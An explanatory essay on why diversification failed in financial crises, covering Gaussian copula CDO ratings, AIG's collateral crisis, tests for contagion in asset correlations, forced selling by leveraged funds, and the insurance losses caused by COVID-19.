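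Coval and colleagues used a simplified version of this model in their simulation. They call 0.20 the default correlation, but their original results match a model in which 0.20 is the weight on Z. Since that weight is √ρ, the correlation between asset values is only 0.04, and their higher setting of 0.60 corresponds to 0.36. The rating agencies often assumed correlations higher than 0.04, so the simulation illustrates how errors spread through tranches but does not reconstruct actual ratings.

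Coval and colleagues also kept the assumption that different pools are independent. If the same Z drives all 40 pools and their other original assumptions are unchanged, the middle tranche of the CDO-squared loses money about 1.7% of the time. The BBB tranches inside it lose money 2.07% of the time, so the second round of pooling barely reduces the risk. Real mortgage pools were closer to this case, since they often contained loans from the same regions and years, and house prices affected all of them.

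### The warning of May 2005

Three years before the crisis, a popular trade showed how badly the Gaussian copula could mislead its users. Hedge funds earned high premiums by selling insurance against losses on the junior tranche of a standard pool of corporate debt, and they bought insurance on the middle tranche of the same pool. They used the model to calculate how much insurance to buy so that, if the outlook for all the companies worsened together, gains on the middle tranche would offset losses on the junior one.

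On May 5, 2005, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. The downgrades surprised the market because the investor Kirk Kerkorian had put $870 million into General Motors the day before. Because the news concerned two companies rather than the whole economy, it made the junior tranche riskier, since a single default can hurt it, but hardly affected the middle tranche, which is safe until several companies have defaulted.

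*A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), a study based on 114 interviews, describes what probably came next. One large hedge fund began to close its position by buying junior insurance and selling middle insurance. This moved prices against other funds with the same trade, and they rushed to get out too. Junior insurance became more expensive and middle insurance cheaper, so the funds lost money on both halves of the trade, even though one half was supposed to protect the other.

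The model had already had trouble matching market prices. Since ρ describes the companies in the pool, it should be the same for every tranche, but analysts had always needed different values to match the prices of different tranches. On some days during the May turmoil, no value of ρ would match them. The Wall Street Journal ran a front-page article on the model's limitations that year, which Donnelly and Embrechts regard as proof that the industry knew about those limitations.

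It is less clear that the funds trusted the model blindly. One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees said traders knew the hedge would work "only … if nothing else changes". The episode also gave no warning of tail dependence. The funds lost money because companies' fortunes diverged, whereas holders of senior tranches in 2008 lost money because so many borrowers defaulted together.

### The dispute over blame

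In 2009 the journalist Felix Salmon called Li's model "the formula that killed Wall Street". The model's Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, although corporate defaults cluster in a crisis. Donnelly and Embrechts argue that many companies would have avoided AAA tranches if they had tested the prices with other copulas, such as the Student t or Gumbel. They also object that a copula describes dependence at a single point in time and contains no economic causes, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate the effects of a fall in house prices.

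Tail dependence can make the senior tranche of a large pool much riskier, even if each bond is no more likely to default. With the first set of inputs used by Coval and colleagues, with a ρ of 0.04, the Gaussian copula gives the senior tranche a less than 0.01% probability of losing money within five years. Replacing it with a Student t copula with four degrees of freedom raises that probability to about 2.7%, which is typical of a BBB bond.

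But a Gaussian copula gives the same 2.7% if ρ is 0.30 instead of 0.04. Someone who saw only how often senior tranches failed could not tell whether the analyst had chosen the wrong copula or the wrong correlation. The CDO-squared in the simulation also collapsed without tail dependence. Coval and colleagues used the Gaussian copula throughout, and doubling the default probability of the bonds was enough to wipe out half the value of an AAA tranche.

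There is good evidence that the inputs were wrong. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what would happen to its ratings if house prices stopped rising. By the firm's account, Fitch replied that its model assumed prices would keep growing by a few percent a year and would start to break down if they were flat. Fitch added that if prices fell by 2% a year, the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. Meanwhile, the loans were getting worse. Lenders increasingly accepted borrowers with little or no proof of income, and lent them more relative to the value of the house.

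Although Donnelly and Embrechts criticize the copula, they too put much of the blame here. They call the stress testing of the US housing market "totally insufficient" and report that firms pushed out risk managers who doubted that house prices could only rise. They consider it preposterous to blame one man or one model for the crisis.

MacKenzie and Spears reach a similar conclusion by looking at where the losses occurred. One of the two main groups of Gaussian copula users worked in the derivatives departments of investment banks, where they applied it to pools of corporate debt. These departments lost money, sometimes a billion dollars at one bank, but MacKenzie and Spears estimate that only a loss of $20 billion to $50 billion would destroy a global bank. Losses of that size came from CDOs made of mortgage-backed securities, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion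 and UBS $22 billion. The derivatives departments were often not involved with these CDOs. Many of the banks and managers that built them did little analysis of their own and relied on the rating agencies.

The agencies had separate groups rating mortgage-backed securities and CDOs. The CDO group took the other group's ratings as given and treated the securities much like corporate bonds. For example, Standard & Poor's introduced a system in 2001 that assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities backed by the same kind of loan, such as subprime mortgages, the same number it used for two companies in one industry. Little data existed for a better estimate. But a mortgage-backed security is a pool of thousands of loans, so two of them, like the pooled flood claims of US counties, should be much more closely correlated than two companies.

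MacKenzie and Spears consider Li's particular contribution far less important than this assumption, the division of labor at the agencies, and the use of default records from good years. The agencies had only partly moved from older one-year models, which were also Gaussian, to Li's method.

Incentives made the errors worse. Banks could download the agencies' software and check whether a planned CDO would get the ratings they wanted. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still support a large AAA tranche. The highest-yielding securities are usually the ones investors consider riskiest, so such a program tends to select securities whose risks the rating model misses. The agencies' errors would then not cancel out across many CDOs, because banks would choose securities that exploited those errors.

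Issuers also paid for the ratings and could choose among agencies. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had shopped for the most lenient agency. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping can explain only part of the failure.

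Specialists kept using the Gaussian copula, a model they disliked, because it was the market standard. In five of MacKenzie and Spears's eight pre-crisis interviews with modelers, the modelers gave their opinion of it. Four were critical, and the fifth admitted that it underestimated extreme events. But their banks' accountants would let traders count the expected profit on a ten-year deal immediately, and pay bonuses on it, only if the valuation followed the market standard. Risk managers judged hedges by the same standard, so a modeler with a better method would have seemed to be holding the wrong hedges and might have lost money for years before being proved right.

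On balance, this evidence suggests that the missing tail dependence was not the main cause. The modelers' testimony is partly self-interested, since it blames other departments, but the size and location of the losses support it. A copula with tail dependence would probably have reduced the share of each CDO that could be rated AAA. But the agencies would still have estimated default probabilities and correlations from the same good years, and banks would still have searched the model for weaknesses.

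### AIG and protection that fails with the thing it protects

Selling loans to investors spread the risk less than intended, because large banks kept many of the senior tranches and a single American insurer, AIG, sold protection on tens of billions of dollars' worth of them. Donnelly and Embrechts recall that the International Monetary Fund wrote in 2006 that spreading the risk in this way had helped to make the financial system more resilient.

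AIG did this through credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if a specified security defaults. A swap resembles an insurance policy, but US law did not regulate it as one, so AIG did not have to set aside reserves. According to the FCIC, its subsidiary AIG Financial Products presented itself to banks as a seller that would still be around after a disaster. AIG's AAA rating made that claim credible.

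The value of such a promise depends on how likely the seller and the security are to fail together, a problem Li had covered in the 2000 paper. In Li's example, protection on a bond is worth 5% of the insured sum a year if the seller is certain to pay. It is worth less if the seller might default, and its value falls further as the correlation between the seller and the bond rises.

At the end of 2007, AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt. Most covered corporate loans and ordinary mortgages held by European banks. Only $78 billion, or 15%, was on CDOs of mixed consumer and commercial debt, but about half of the assets behind these were subprime mortgages. AIG had decided by 2005 to stop insuring new CDOs that contained subprime loans because it saw lending standards slipping, but it still had the swaps it had already sold.

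AIG had insured mainly "super-senior" tranches, which rank even above AAA, and as late as March 2009 its main regulator reported that it had lost nothing to defaults on them. But its swaps were still dangerous, because many required AIG to hand over collateral (cash or securities held as a guarantee) if the insured tranches fell in price or if AIG's own credit rating fell. Specialist bond insurers did not have this problem, because regulations forbade them to pay out before actual losses occurred. Until 2007, AIG did not model the risk that collateral demands would use up its cash.

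The collateral AIG had posted on these swaps rose from $2.9 billion at the end of 2007 to $13.8 billion in June 2008 and $32.8 billion in September. The $78 billion of CDO swaps accounted for 96% of the September total. On July 1, AIG had $17.6 billion in cash and similar assets. Its credit rating fell in September, which triggered demands for more than $20 billion in further collateral, so AIG needed the most cash when it was least able to borrow.

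AIG's insurance subsidiaries, a separate part of the company, had the same weakness. They lent securities to banks and brokers in return for cash, which they would have to repay when the securities came back. Such programs usually keep the cash in short-term assets that are easy to sell, but AIG had put most of it into AAA mortgage-backed securities. When borrowers heard that AIG was in trouble, they returned the securities and asked for their cash back, about $24 billion of it between September 12 and 30. The mortgage securities had lost much of their value and were hard to sell, so AIG had to find billions elsewhere. Falling prices for mortgage securities drained cash in the same month from both the swaps and the lending program, which had looked like different businesses.

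On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve announced a loan of up to $85 billion to AIG. By August 2009, total government help had reached about $145 billion, or 1% of US annual output. The protection that banks had bought from AIG survived because the government, which had not sold it, rescued the company.

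## Did asset prices really fall together in 2008, and why?

Losses in 2008 spread far beyond mortgage securities and the firms that had insured them. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about 37% that year, including dividends. Shares in US property companies lost about 38%, stocks in other developed countries 43% in dollars, stocks in emerging markets 53% and US junk bonds 26%. An investor with equal amounts in all five would have lost about 40%, slightly more than one who held only the S&P 500.

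The 2008 crisis alone can't show whether markets usually fall together in crises, so economists have compared correlations in calm and turbulent periods. These comparisons can mislead, because turbulence can raise the measured correlation between two markets even if the link between them stays the same.

### Correlations in good and bad months

*When Diversification Fails* (Page and Panariello, 2018) compares monthly returns on US stocks with those on stocks in other developed countries from January 1970 to June 2017. The correlation between the two was 0.87 in the worst 1% of months for US stocks and -0.17 in the best 1%. Foreign stocks therefore gave US investors little diversification when US stocks fell most, which is when they needed it.

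The worst 1% of 570 months is only about six months, too few for a reliable correlation. Page and Panariello, of the investment manager T. Rowe Price, therefore used every month but gave the worst ones more weight. The worst 1% of months get half of the total weight, the next 1% get a quarter, and so on. This makes the estimate less sensitive to a single odd month, but about six months still account for half of the weight behind the 0.87.

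US stocks were also more correlated with emerging-market stocks, property, corporate bonds and hedge funds in sell-offs than in rallies. This was true even of "market-neutral" hedge funds, which try to avoid exposure to the stock market. In an earlier study with data up to February 2008, Page and two colleagues had found that mortgage-backed securities were among the few assets that seemed to move more independently of stocks when markets fell. By the last quarter of 2008, these securities were falling with other risky assets.

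Private equity and directly owned property seem to diversify better, but partly because of how their managers report returns. These assets rarely trade, so reported quarterly returns are in effect moving averages of the true ones. Suppose a property fund's true returns are identical to the stock market's, but it reports the average of the last four quarters. If stock returns are independent from one quarter to the next, the fund's reported returns will have a correlation of only 0.5 with them. Over rolling one-year periods the correlation rises to 0.75, still well below the true value of 1.

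Correlation also doesn't measure the size of losses. To estimate that, investors use a portfolio's equity beta, the percentage change in its value that typically goes with a 1% change in stock prices. Page and Panariello cite a 2009 study by Leibowitz and Bova of a portfolio spread over US stocks, US bonds, foreign stocks, emerging-market stocks and property companies. Its beta rose from 0.65 to 0.95 during the 2008 crisis. If US stocks fell by 30%, an investor who relied on the earlier beta would expect to lose about 20%, but the later beta implies a loss of about 29%. The portfolio did 9 percentage points worse than a mix of 60% US stocks and 40% US bonds.

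### Why turbulence raises measured correlation

Suppose that market Y always moves by half as much as market X, plus a change of its own that is unrelated to X. In ordinary times X has a variance of 1, so it contributes 0.25 to the variance of Y. Y's own changes contribute the other 0.75. The correlation between the markets is 0.5, the square root of X's 25% share of Y's variance.

If the variance of X quadruples while everything else stays the same, X contributes 1 to the variance of Y, and Y's own changes still contribute 0.75, so X's share rises to 57%. The correlation becomes 0.76, although Y responds to X exactly as before.

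Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997), in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, derived the general rule for normally distributed returns. Let r be the correlation over all periods, and let k be the variance of X in the selected periods divided by its variance over all periods. The correlation in the selected periods is then

r / √(r² + (1 - r²)/k).

This is larger than r whenever k is greater than 1 and r is positive. Suppose r is 0.5, and an analyst picks out the 5% of days on which X rose most and the 5% on which it fell most. The correlation will be 0.77 on those days and 0.42 on the rest. The analyst might conclude that the relation between the markets changes under stress, even though only the choice of days differs.

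Boyer and colleagues showed that real data can produce this illusion. They used daily changes in the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar from 1991 to 1998, which had an overall correlation of 0.50. On the 10% of days with the most extreme moves in the mark, the correlation was 0.73, and on the other days it was 0.39. But when they simulated normally distributed data with a constant correlation, 90% of the results lay between 0.71 and 0.83 for the extreme days and between 0.37 and 0.46 for the others. Both real figures fall within these ranges. Boyer and colleagues noted other evidence that correlations do change, and they advised fitting a model that allows for separate calm and turbulent regimes, then testing whether the correlation differs between them.

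Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, applied the same reasoning to stock market crises. Many economists tested for "contagion" by looking for a significant rise in the correlation between two markets after a shock to one of them. Forbes and Rigobon turned the formula around to remove the effect of volatility. If c is the correlation measured in a turbulent period, and k is now the variance in that period divided by the variance in a calm one, the underlying correlation is

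c / √(1 + (k - 1)(1 - c²)).

With c = 0.76 and k = 4, this gives back the original 0.5.

Their main case was the crash of the Hong Kong stock market in October 1997. Over the next month, Hong Kong's correlation with 27 other markets averaged 0.53, compared with 0.20 over the previous 21 months. Fifteen of the markets showed a statistically significant rise in correlation. After the adjustment, the averages were 0.32 and 0.22, and only Italy showed a significant rise. Forbes and Rigobon obtained similar results for the Mexican peso crisis of 1994 and the US crash of 1987. They concluded that the markets had been closely linked all along.

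### How much of the evidence survives?

The bias cannot explain the correlation of 0.87, because selecting only the worst months has the opposite effect. Extreme days in both directions include large gains and large losses, so X varies widely among them. It varies much less among the worst days, since it fell sharply on all of them. Boyer and colleagues calculate that the variance of X within its worst 10% of days is only 17% of its usual variance, which reduces a correlation of 0.5 to 0.23. Within the worst 1% of days, the formula gives 0.18.

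Page and Panariello checked for this effect by simulating normally distributed returns with the same averages, volatilities and overall correlation as the real ones, and weighting them the same way. The simulated correlation fell toward both ends of the ranking, while the real one rose in the sell-offs. With their weights, normally distributed returns would need a constant correlation of about 0.97 to produce 0.87 in the worst months. That would also produce 0.87 in the best months, when the actual correlation was -0.17.

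The formula in Page and Panariello's appendix measures each return from its average over all months rather than its average in the bad months. Applied literally, it would give a correlation of almost 0.9 in both tails for normally distributed returns with an overall correlation of 0.6. The simulated benchmark doesn't show this, which suggests that the actual calculation used averages within the tail. Under either version, normally distributed returns would have the same correlation in falls and rises, so the difference between the two tails is better evidence than the 0.87 alone.

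Daily data show a similar but milder asymmetry. *Quantifying the Behavior of Stock Correlations under Market Stress (Digest Summary)* (Arnold, 2013) summarizes a study of 72 years of prices for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The average correlation between the stocks rose when the index made extreme gains or losses, and it rose more during losses. Turbulence could explain why correlation rose in both cases, but it could explain the larger rise during losses only if the falls were also more violent than the rallies.

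Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005), in *'Some Contagion, Some Interdependence'*, argue that the finding of "no contagion" depends on unrealistic assumptions about shocks that affect only one country. Part of the extra volatility in Hong Kong came from local news that should not have moved other markets. An adjustment that treats all the extra volatility as a shock to those markets overstates how much correlations should have risen without contagion, and so hides some real contagion. Corsetti and colleagues found contagion from Hong Kong in at least five of 17 countries, while existing tests could detect it in only one.

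Such tests are also weak when a crisis is short. *Testing for contagion using correlations* (2001), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, warns that a crisis period usually contains few observations, which makes a real change hard to detect. In Forbes and Rigobon's results, for example, France's adjusted correlation with Hong Kong was 0.30 over the full period and 0.60 in the month of turmoil, yet the increase was not statistically significant in their test. A failure to find contagion in one month of data is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

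Rigobon later became more cautious. *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (Rigobon, 2016), a review for the Bank of England, argues that no single technique can solve the problem. If two markets affect each other, or both respond to something the analyst can't observe, a change in volatility alters the correlation in ways that a simple adjustment can't undo.

The rise in beta that Leibowitz and Bova found is harder to explain as a statistical illusion. Beta is the slope of the relation between two returns. In the example of X and Y, it stays at one half when X becomes more volatile, even though the correlation rises to 0.76. The rise in the portfolio's beta from 0.65 to 0.95 therefore suggests that the portfolio responded more strongly to falling stock prices, or that other forces were pushing all its assets down at the same time. The estimate comes from a single crisis, but the portfolio's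 poor return supports the same conclusion.

For an investor, it may not matter whether the link has changed. If someone holds equal amounts of X and Y, the portfolio's standard deviation in ordinary times is 13% lower than the average of the two assets' standard deviations. When the variance of X quadruples, it is only 6% lower. More than half of the benefit of diversification has gone, without any contagion. Economists have good reason to adjust correlations when they study how crises spread, but an investor who used the adjusted figures to estimate losses in a crisis would underestimate them.

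### Recessions and shared lenders

The simplest explanation for a joint fall is a common cause, such as a recession, which reduces company profits, rents and borrowers' ability to repay their debts, often in many countries at once. In calm years, investors mostly respond to news about particular companies or countries, and the effects of this news tend to cancel out in a large portfolio. In a severe recession, they respond mostly to news about the whole economy. Prices can then move together much more closely than usual, even if each asset's sensitivity to the economy hasn't changed.

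The 2008 recession was deep and global, so it must explain much of the fall in asset prices. It is less obvious how trouble in subprime mortgages led to such large losses. Rigobon puts the value of securities backed by these mortgages at $860 billion in 2007, less than 4% of a financial system of more than $25 trillion. Even if they had all become worthless, the direct loss would have been far smaller than what investors lost in stocks, property and corporate debt.

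A small loss can spread through a shared lender. A bank that loses money in one country may have to cut its lending in another, even if the two countries barely trade. Rigobon notes that economists developed this theory to explain the Asian crisis of 1997, in which the shared lenders were Japanese banks. Trade can link countries in a similar way, since two countries that sell to the same customer both suffer when that customer stops buying.

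These links don't always spread a crisis. Currency collapses in Brazil in 1999, Turkey in 2000 and Argentina in 2002 had little effect abroad, except in small countries with close ties to the one in crisis, as Uruguay had to Argentina. A diversified investor could have lost little in all three and concluded that spreading money across distant countries still worked. A good theory of joint losses has to explain these cases too.

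### Debt that behaves like stock

Corporate bonds usually diversify a portfolio of stocks because bondholders don't share in a company's ordinary ups and downs. In 1974, the economist Robert Merton described why this protection fades. A company's bondholders are like someone who owns a safe bond and has also sold insurance on the value of the company's assets. They receive what the company promised unless its assets are worth less than its debt, in which case the company defaults and they get what is left.

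Suppose a company owes 80 and its assets fall by 10%, from 150 to 135. It can still repay the debt in full, so the shareholders bear the whole loss, and their stake falls from 70 to 55. But if the assets are worth only 70 when the debt comes due and then lose 10%, the bondholders' share falls from 70 to 63, the same 10% loss they would bear if they owned the company outright. Before the debt comes due, bondholders become exposed to the assets' losses more gradually, because bond prices fall as default becomes more likely.

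A corporate bond's price depends mainly on interest rates in calm times, but in a crisis it depends increasingly on the value of the company, which also determines the stock price. A correlation between stock and bond prices estimated from calm years therefore no longer holds when the company gets into trouble. The senior tranches of mortgage securities were an extreme case of this shift.

Other investments contain similar hidden insurance contracts. Page and Panariello cite research by Agarwal and Naik, who found that many hedge fund strategies have returns like those from selling insurance against a fall in the stock market. Such a fund earns a small, steady income in most months and loses heavily in a crash. The currency "carry trade" often follows the same pattern. Investors borrow in a currency with low interest rates, such as the yen, and lend in one with high rates, such as the Australian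 dollar. They earn the difference until a panic, when investors sell the riskier currencies and buy the safer ones. Both strategies seem largely unrelated to stocks until stocks fall sharply.

### Forced selling

Investors who have borrowed can also spread losses between assets that have no economic connection. Suppose a fund uses 20 of its own capital and 80 of borrowed money to buy 50 of asset A and 50 of asset B. Its lenders limit its assets to five times its capital. Suppose A then falls by 10%.

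| | Value of A | Value of B | Debt | Capital | Assets divided by capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 5.0 |
| After A falls by 10% | 45 | 50 | 80 | 15 | 6.3 |
| After the fund sells 20 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 60 | 15 | 5.0 |

The fund has lost 5, a quarter of its capital. With capital of 15, it can hold assets of only 75, so it must sell 20 and repay debt. If it sells both assets in proportion to its holdings, it sells about 9.5 of A and 10.5 of B. The fund sells more of B than of A even though there has been no bad news about B.

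A fund that keeps its assets at L times its capital must sell assets worth L - 1 times its loss. With L = 5, it sells $4 of assets for every $1 it loses. A fund without debt has L = 1, so it does not have to sell anything.

If the fund is large, its sales will lower prices. Suppose they lower the prices of both A and B by 2%. The fund loses another 1.5 on the assets it still holds and must sell 6 more. If each further sale caused the same loss per unit sold, total sales would come to about 29. Other funds that own B would also lose money. If one of them has borrowed and also owns a third asset, C, it may have to sell C, so bad news about A eventually lowers the price of an asset the first fund never owned.

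The spiral is worse if lenders respond to the fall in A by cutting the limit from five times the fund's capital to four. The fund can then hold assets of only 60 and must immediately sell 35 instead of 20. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2007), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, modeled how the ease of trading an asset (market liquidity) and the ease with which traders can borrow (funding liquidity) affect each other. Professional traders normally steady prices by buying when others need to sell, but they do it largely with borrowed money. When losses or stricter lenders limit their borrowing, they buy less and assets become harder to sell, which may lead lenders to demand still more security.

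The same traders often operate in many markets, so a shortage of funding can make many assets hard to sell at once. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use the 2009 version of their model to explain this pattern and the "flight to quality," in which investors abandon risky assets for safe ones.

Forced selling also helps explain why correlations rise more when prices fall than when they rise. Cont and Wagalath (2012), in *Fire sales forensics*, describe a fund with assets of $100 million and debt of $90 million, whose assets may not exceed twelve times its capital. It can lose up to 1.8% of its assets without having to sell any. If it loses 5%, it has to sell $35 million of assets. Gains of the same size don't force it to buy. A record of small gains and losses would therefore not show the correlation that forced selling would create after a large loss.

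Cont and Wagalath modeled funds that start to sell when their value falls below a threshold, and simulated a million price histories. The economic news about each asset was independent of the news about the others, but forced selling still produced substantial correlations between the assets.

They then estimated how much forced selling there was after Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest US investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15, 2008. They inferred from the change in correlations that forced sales in nine funds that track sectors of the S&P 500 totaled $86 billion by the end of the year. This came to $1.2 billion a day, compared with a normal daily trading volume of $5.1 billion. For the large European companies in the Euro Stoxx 50 index, the estimate was €350 billion, or about a third of normal trading volume.

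These figures are probably too high. The method assumes that the correlations due to economic news stayed the same after Lehman failed, and attributes the rest to forced sales. But the bankruptcy was news about the whole economy, so some of the extra correlation must have come from investors who revised their expectations without being short of money. Large withdrawals did take place, however. Cont and Wagalath cite a study by Fratzscher of more than 16,000 equity funds and 8,000 bond funds, in which investors on balance withdrew money from all 50 countries, in some cases up to 30% of the funds' assets.

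### The quantitative funds of August 2007

An episode a year earlier gives clearer evidence of forced selling, because the wider market hardly moved when it began. Quantitative hedge funds use computer models to choose hundreds of stocks to buy and hundreds to "short", which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. In a market-neutral fund, the two sides offset each other, so a general rise or fall in stock prices should have little effect on the fund's value.

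Many of these funds lost heavily on August 7 and 8, 2007. They lost more on August 9, when the S&P 500 fell by nearly 3%, but recovered much of their losses on August 10. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites newspaper reports of month-to-date losses of between 5% and 30% at some of the most consistently successful funds. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns were normally distributed, even one such day would be unlikely in many times the age of the universe.

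Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy that each day bought the previous day's worst-performing stocks and shorted the best. Its losses and rebound were similar to the funds'. They proposed that a large fund or bank had quickly closed a market-neutral portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages or other credit. In their explanation, this lowered the prices of the stocks it had owned and raised the prices of those it had shorted. Other funds had chosen many of the same stocks, so they lost on both sides and began to close their positions too.

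They called this explanation tentative, but the rebound supports it. Prices that fall because someone needs cash should recover once the selling stops, whereas bad economic news would have lowered them for longer. Khandani and Lo (2011) studied the episode again using transaction data, in a second paper of the same title. Their simulations pointed to a brief burst of selling on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They also suggested that some of the traders who usually absorb such sales withdrew starting on August 8.

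Cont and Wagalath reached a similar conclusion from price correlations alone. They inferred that a liquidated portfolio had been long 250 S&P 500 stocks and short 237. The liquidation's effects on the index nearly canceled out, which would explain why ordinary index funds were affected so little.

Each fund was well diversified by the usual standards, with hundreds of positions and little exposure to the market. The danger came from the overlap between its positions and those of other funds, which no fund could have discovered from its own holdings alone.

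The effects of forced selling in 2008 are much harder to separate from those of the recession. US stocks kept falling until March 2009, which suggests that most of the decline reflected worse prospects for companies rather than temporary pressure to sell. Forced selling probably explains more of why prices fell so fast in late 2008, and why assets with such different prospects fell at the same time.

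### What still diversified in 2008

Government bonds were the main exception. An index of long-term US government bonds (Treasuries) returned about 24% in 2008. Investors bought them for safety, and the Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates, which raises the prices of existing bonds by making their fixed payments more attractive. A broad index of US bonds returned about 5%, so a portfolio with 60% in the S&P 500 and 40% in that index lost about 20%, slightly more than half the loss on stocks alone.

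Catastrophe bonds also held up well. Insurers use these bonds to pass disaster risk to investors, who put up money at the start, receive interest and usually get their money back after a few years. If a specified disaster occurs, some or all of the money goes to the insurer instead. Recessions don't cause hurricanes or earthquakes, so the bonds should have little connection with the stock market. Most of them behaved as expected, and the catastrophe bond market as a whole ended 2008 with a small gain.

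But four catastrophe bonds had a hidden link to Lehman Brothers. Each bond had a trust that invested the investors' money in securities and held them as collateral. The trust passed the income from these securities to a Lehman subsidiary, which promised in return to pay a steady rate of interest and make up any fall in the securities' value. When Lehman went bankrupt, it could no longer keep this promise, and some of the collateral had already lost value in the crisis. Investors in some of these bonds lost money even though no disaster had triggered a payment to the insurers.

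The investors were right that earthquakes and bank failures were unrelated. The way the bonds' collateral was invested linked them to Lehman, much as AIG's insurance subsidiaries had tied their cash to mortgage securities. A longer record of earthquakes and stock prices would not have revealed this link, but the bonds' legal documents named Lehman as the counterparty. After 2008, issuers generally moved to simpler and safer collateral, such as money market funds that hold Treasuries.

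### When stocks and bonds fall together

Government bonds did well in 2008 because of the kind of crisis it was. The price of a bond is today's value of its future payments, and that value falls when interest rates rise. At an interest rate of 2%, a promise of 100 in ten years is worth about 82. At 4%, it is worth about 68, or 18% less. Stocks are also claims on future payments, so higher rates tend to lower their prices too. In a recession with low inflation, profits and interest rates both fall, so stocks lose value and bonds gain. If high inflation drives up interest rates, stocks and bonds can both lose value.

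Page and Panariello found that in monthly data from 1973 to 2017, Treasuries usually protected investors when stocks sold off, but stocks did not reliably protect them when Treasuries sold off. The correlation between the two had been mostly positive in the 1970s and 1980s, when inflation was a greater concern. They noted that both markets fell in 2013, after the Federal Reserve first spoke of reducing its bond purchases, and warned that a shock to inflation or interest rates could make the correlation positive again.

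This happened in 2022, when US inflation passed 9% in June and the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 4% over the year. The S&P 500 returned about -18%, and the broad index of US bonds about -13%. A portfolio with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds lost about 16%. The same mix had lost only about 20% in 2008, when stocks did twice as badly. Long-term Treasuries, which had offered the best protection in 2008, lost about 29%, more than stocks.

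In April 2025, US government bonds protected investors against falling stocks for only a few days. On April 2, US President Donald Trump announced high tariffs on imports from most countries, and the S&P 500 fell by about 12% over the next four trading days. For the first two of those days, investors bought Treasuries as they had in 2008, and the yield on ten-year bonds (the annual return to someone who buys at the current price) fell to about 4%. On April 7 and 8, stocks and Treasuries fell together. By April 11 the yield had risen to about 4.5%, so anyone who had bought ten-year Treasuries for safety a week earlier had lost about 4%.

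## Why did the pandemic hit so many kinds of insurance at once?

Insurers invest premiums in stocks and bonds until they need the money for claims, so a disaster that also frightens investors can both increase claims and shrink the investments meant to pay them. Many insurers feared this in the spring of 2020. US stock prices had fallen by about a third in five weeks, and COVID-19 was producing claims in lines of business that normally have little to do with one another. Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where dozens of insurers sell cover for large and unusual risks. Its chairman, Bruce Carnegie-Brown, said that "a pandemic is everywhere at the same time," and its firms faced claims in 16 lines (Hussain, 2020).

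### How one virus reached separate lines

Some claims came from illness and death. Others arose because governments closed businesses, banned gatherings and restricted travel to slow the virus, and because a recession followed.

| Line of business | What it normally pays for | How COVID-19 caused claims |
|---|---|---|
| Life | A policyholder's death | Deaths from the disease |
| Workers' compensation | Injury or illness caused by work | Infections at work |
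| Event cancellation | Costs and lost income when an event can't go ahead | Bans on gatherings |
| Business interruption | Income lost while a business can't operate, usually after a fire or other damage | Orders to close |
| Travel | Cancelled trips and medical care abroad | Border closures and illness |
| Trade credit | Customers' unpaid bills | Customers that ran out of money |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Lawsuits against company managers | Suits over how managers handled the crisis |

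Event cancellation insurers suffered some of the worst losses relative to their premiums. Carrier Management (2021) put those premiums at $500 million to $600 million a year worldwide before the pandemic, and COVID-19 losses at up to $6 billion, or 10 to 12 years of premiums. The pool had looked well diversified because a storm that stops a concert in Chicago doesn't affect a trade fair in Frankfurt, but bans on gatherings stopped both. Canceling the Tokyo Olympics alone could have cost insurers $2 billion to $3 billion, but the organizers held the Games a year late.

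### The forecast of May 2020

Lloyd's estimated in *COVID-19 will see historic losses across the global insurance industry* (2020) that non-life insurers worldwide would lose about $107 billion on claims in 2020 and another $96 billion on their investments. The claims losses were similar to those of the worst hurricane years, 2005 and 2017, but each hurricane in those years struck a limited area over hours or days.

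Lloyd's expected its market to pay $3 billion to $4.3 billion in pandemic claims, compared with $4.7 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and $4.8 billion for the three big hurricanes of 2017. Event cancellation made up 31% of the expected payouts, property 29% and credit 11%. Fifteen other classes made up the remaining 29%. A Lloyd's insurer that had avoided event cancellation, the most obvious danger, could still have had claims in many other classes.

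In November 2020, Carnegie-Brown said that the industry's losses would exceed $107 billion. Milliman's *Themes emerging from Q1 2020 earnings releases for non-life insurance companies* (2020) cites an earlier, lower estimate of $40 billion to $80 billion by the research firm Dowling Partners, which assumed that courts and governments would not override the wording of business interruption policies.

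### What insurers actually paid

The most widely quoted total comes from the insurance broker Howden, which counted about $44 billion in COVID-19 losses announced by insurers and reinsurers by the third quarter of 2021. That made the pandemic the industry's third most expensive catastrophe, after September 11 and Hurricane Katrina. Katrina cost about $82 billion, according to Gallin (2022), *COVID-19 the third costliest catastrophe event for re/insurers, says Howden*. Howden's *Times are a-changin'* (2022) calls a total of $100 billion or more for the pandemic "manifestly improbable".

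The $44 billion includes life insurance, which the Lloyd's forecast left out. Reuters' *Life insurers adapt pandemic risk models after claims jump* (2022) puts reported life claims at $3.5 billion in 2020 and $5.5 billion in the first nine months of 2021. Non-life losses were therefore about $35 billion, a third of the $107 billion Lloyd's forecast.

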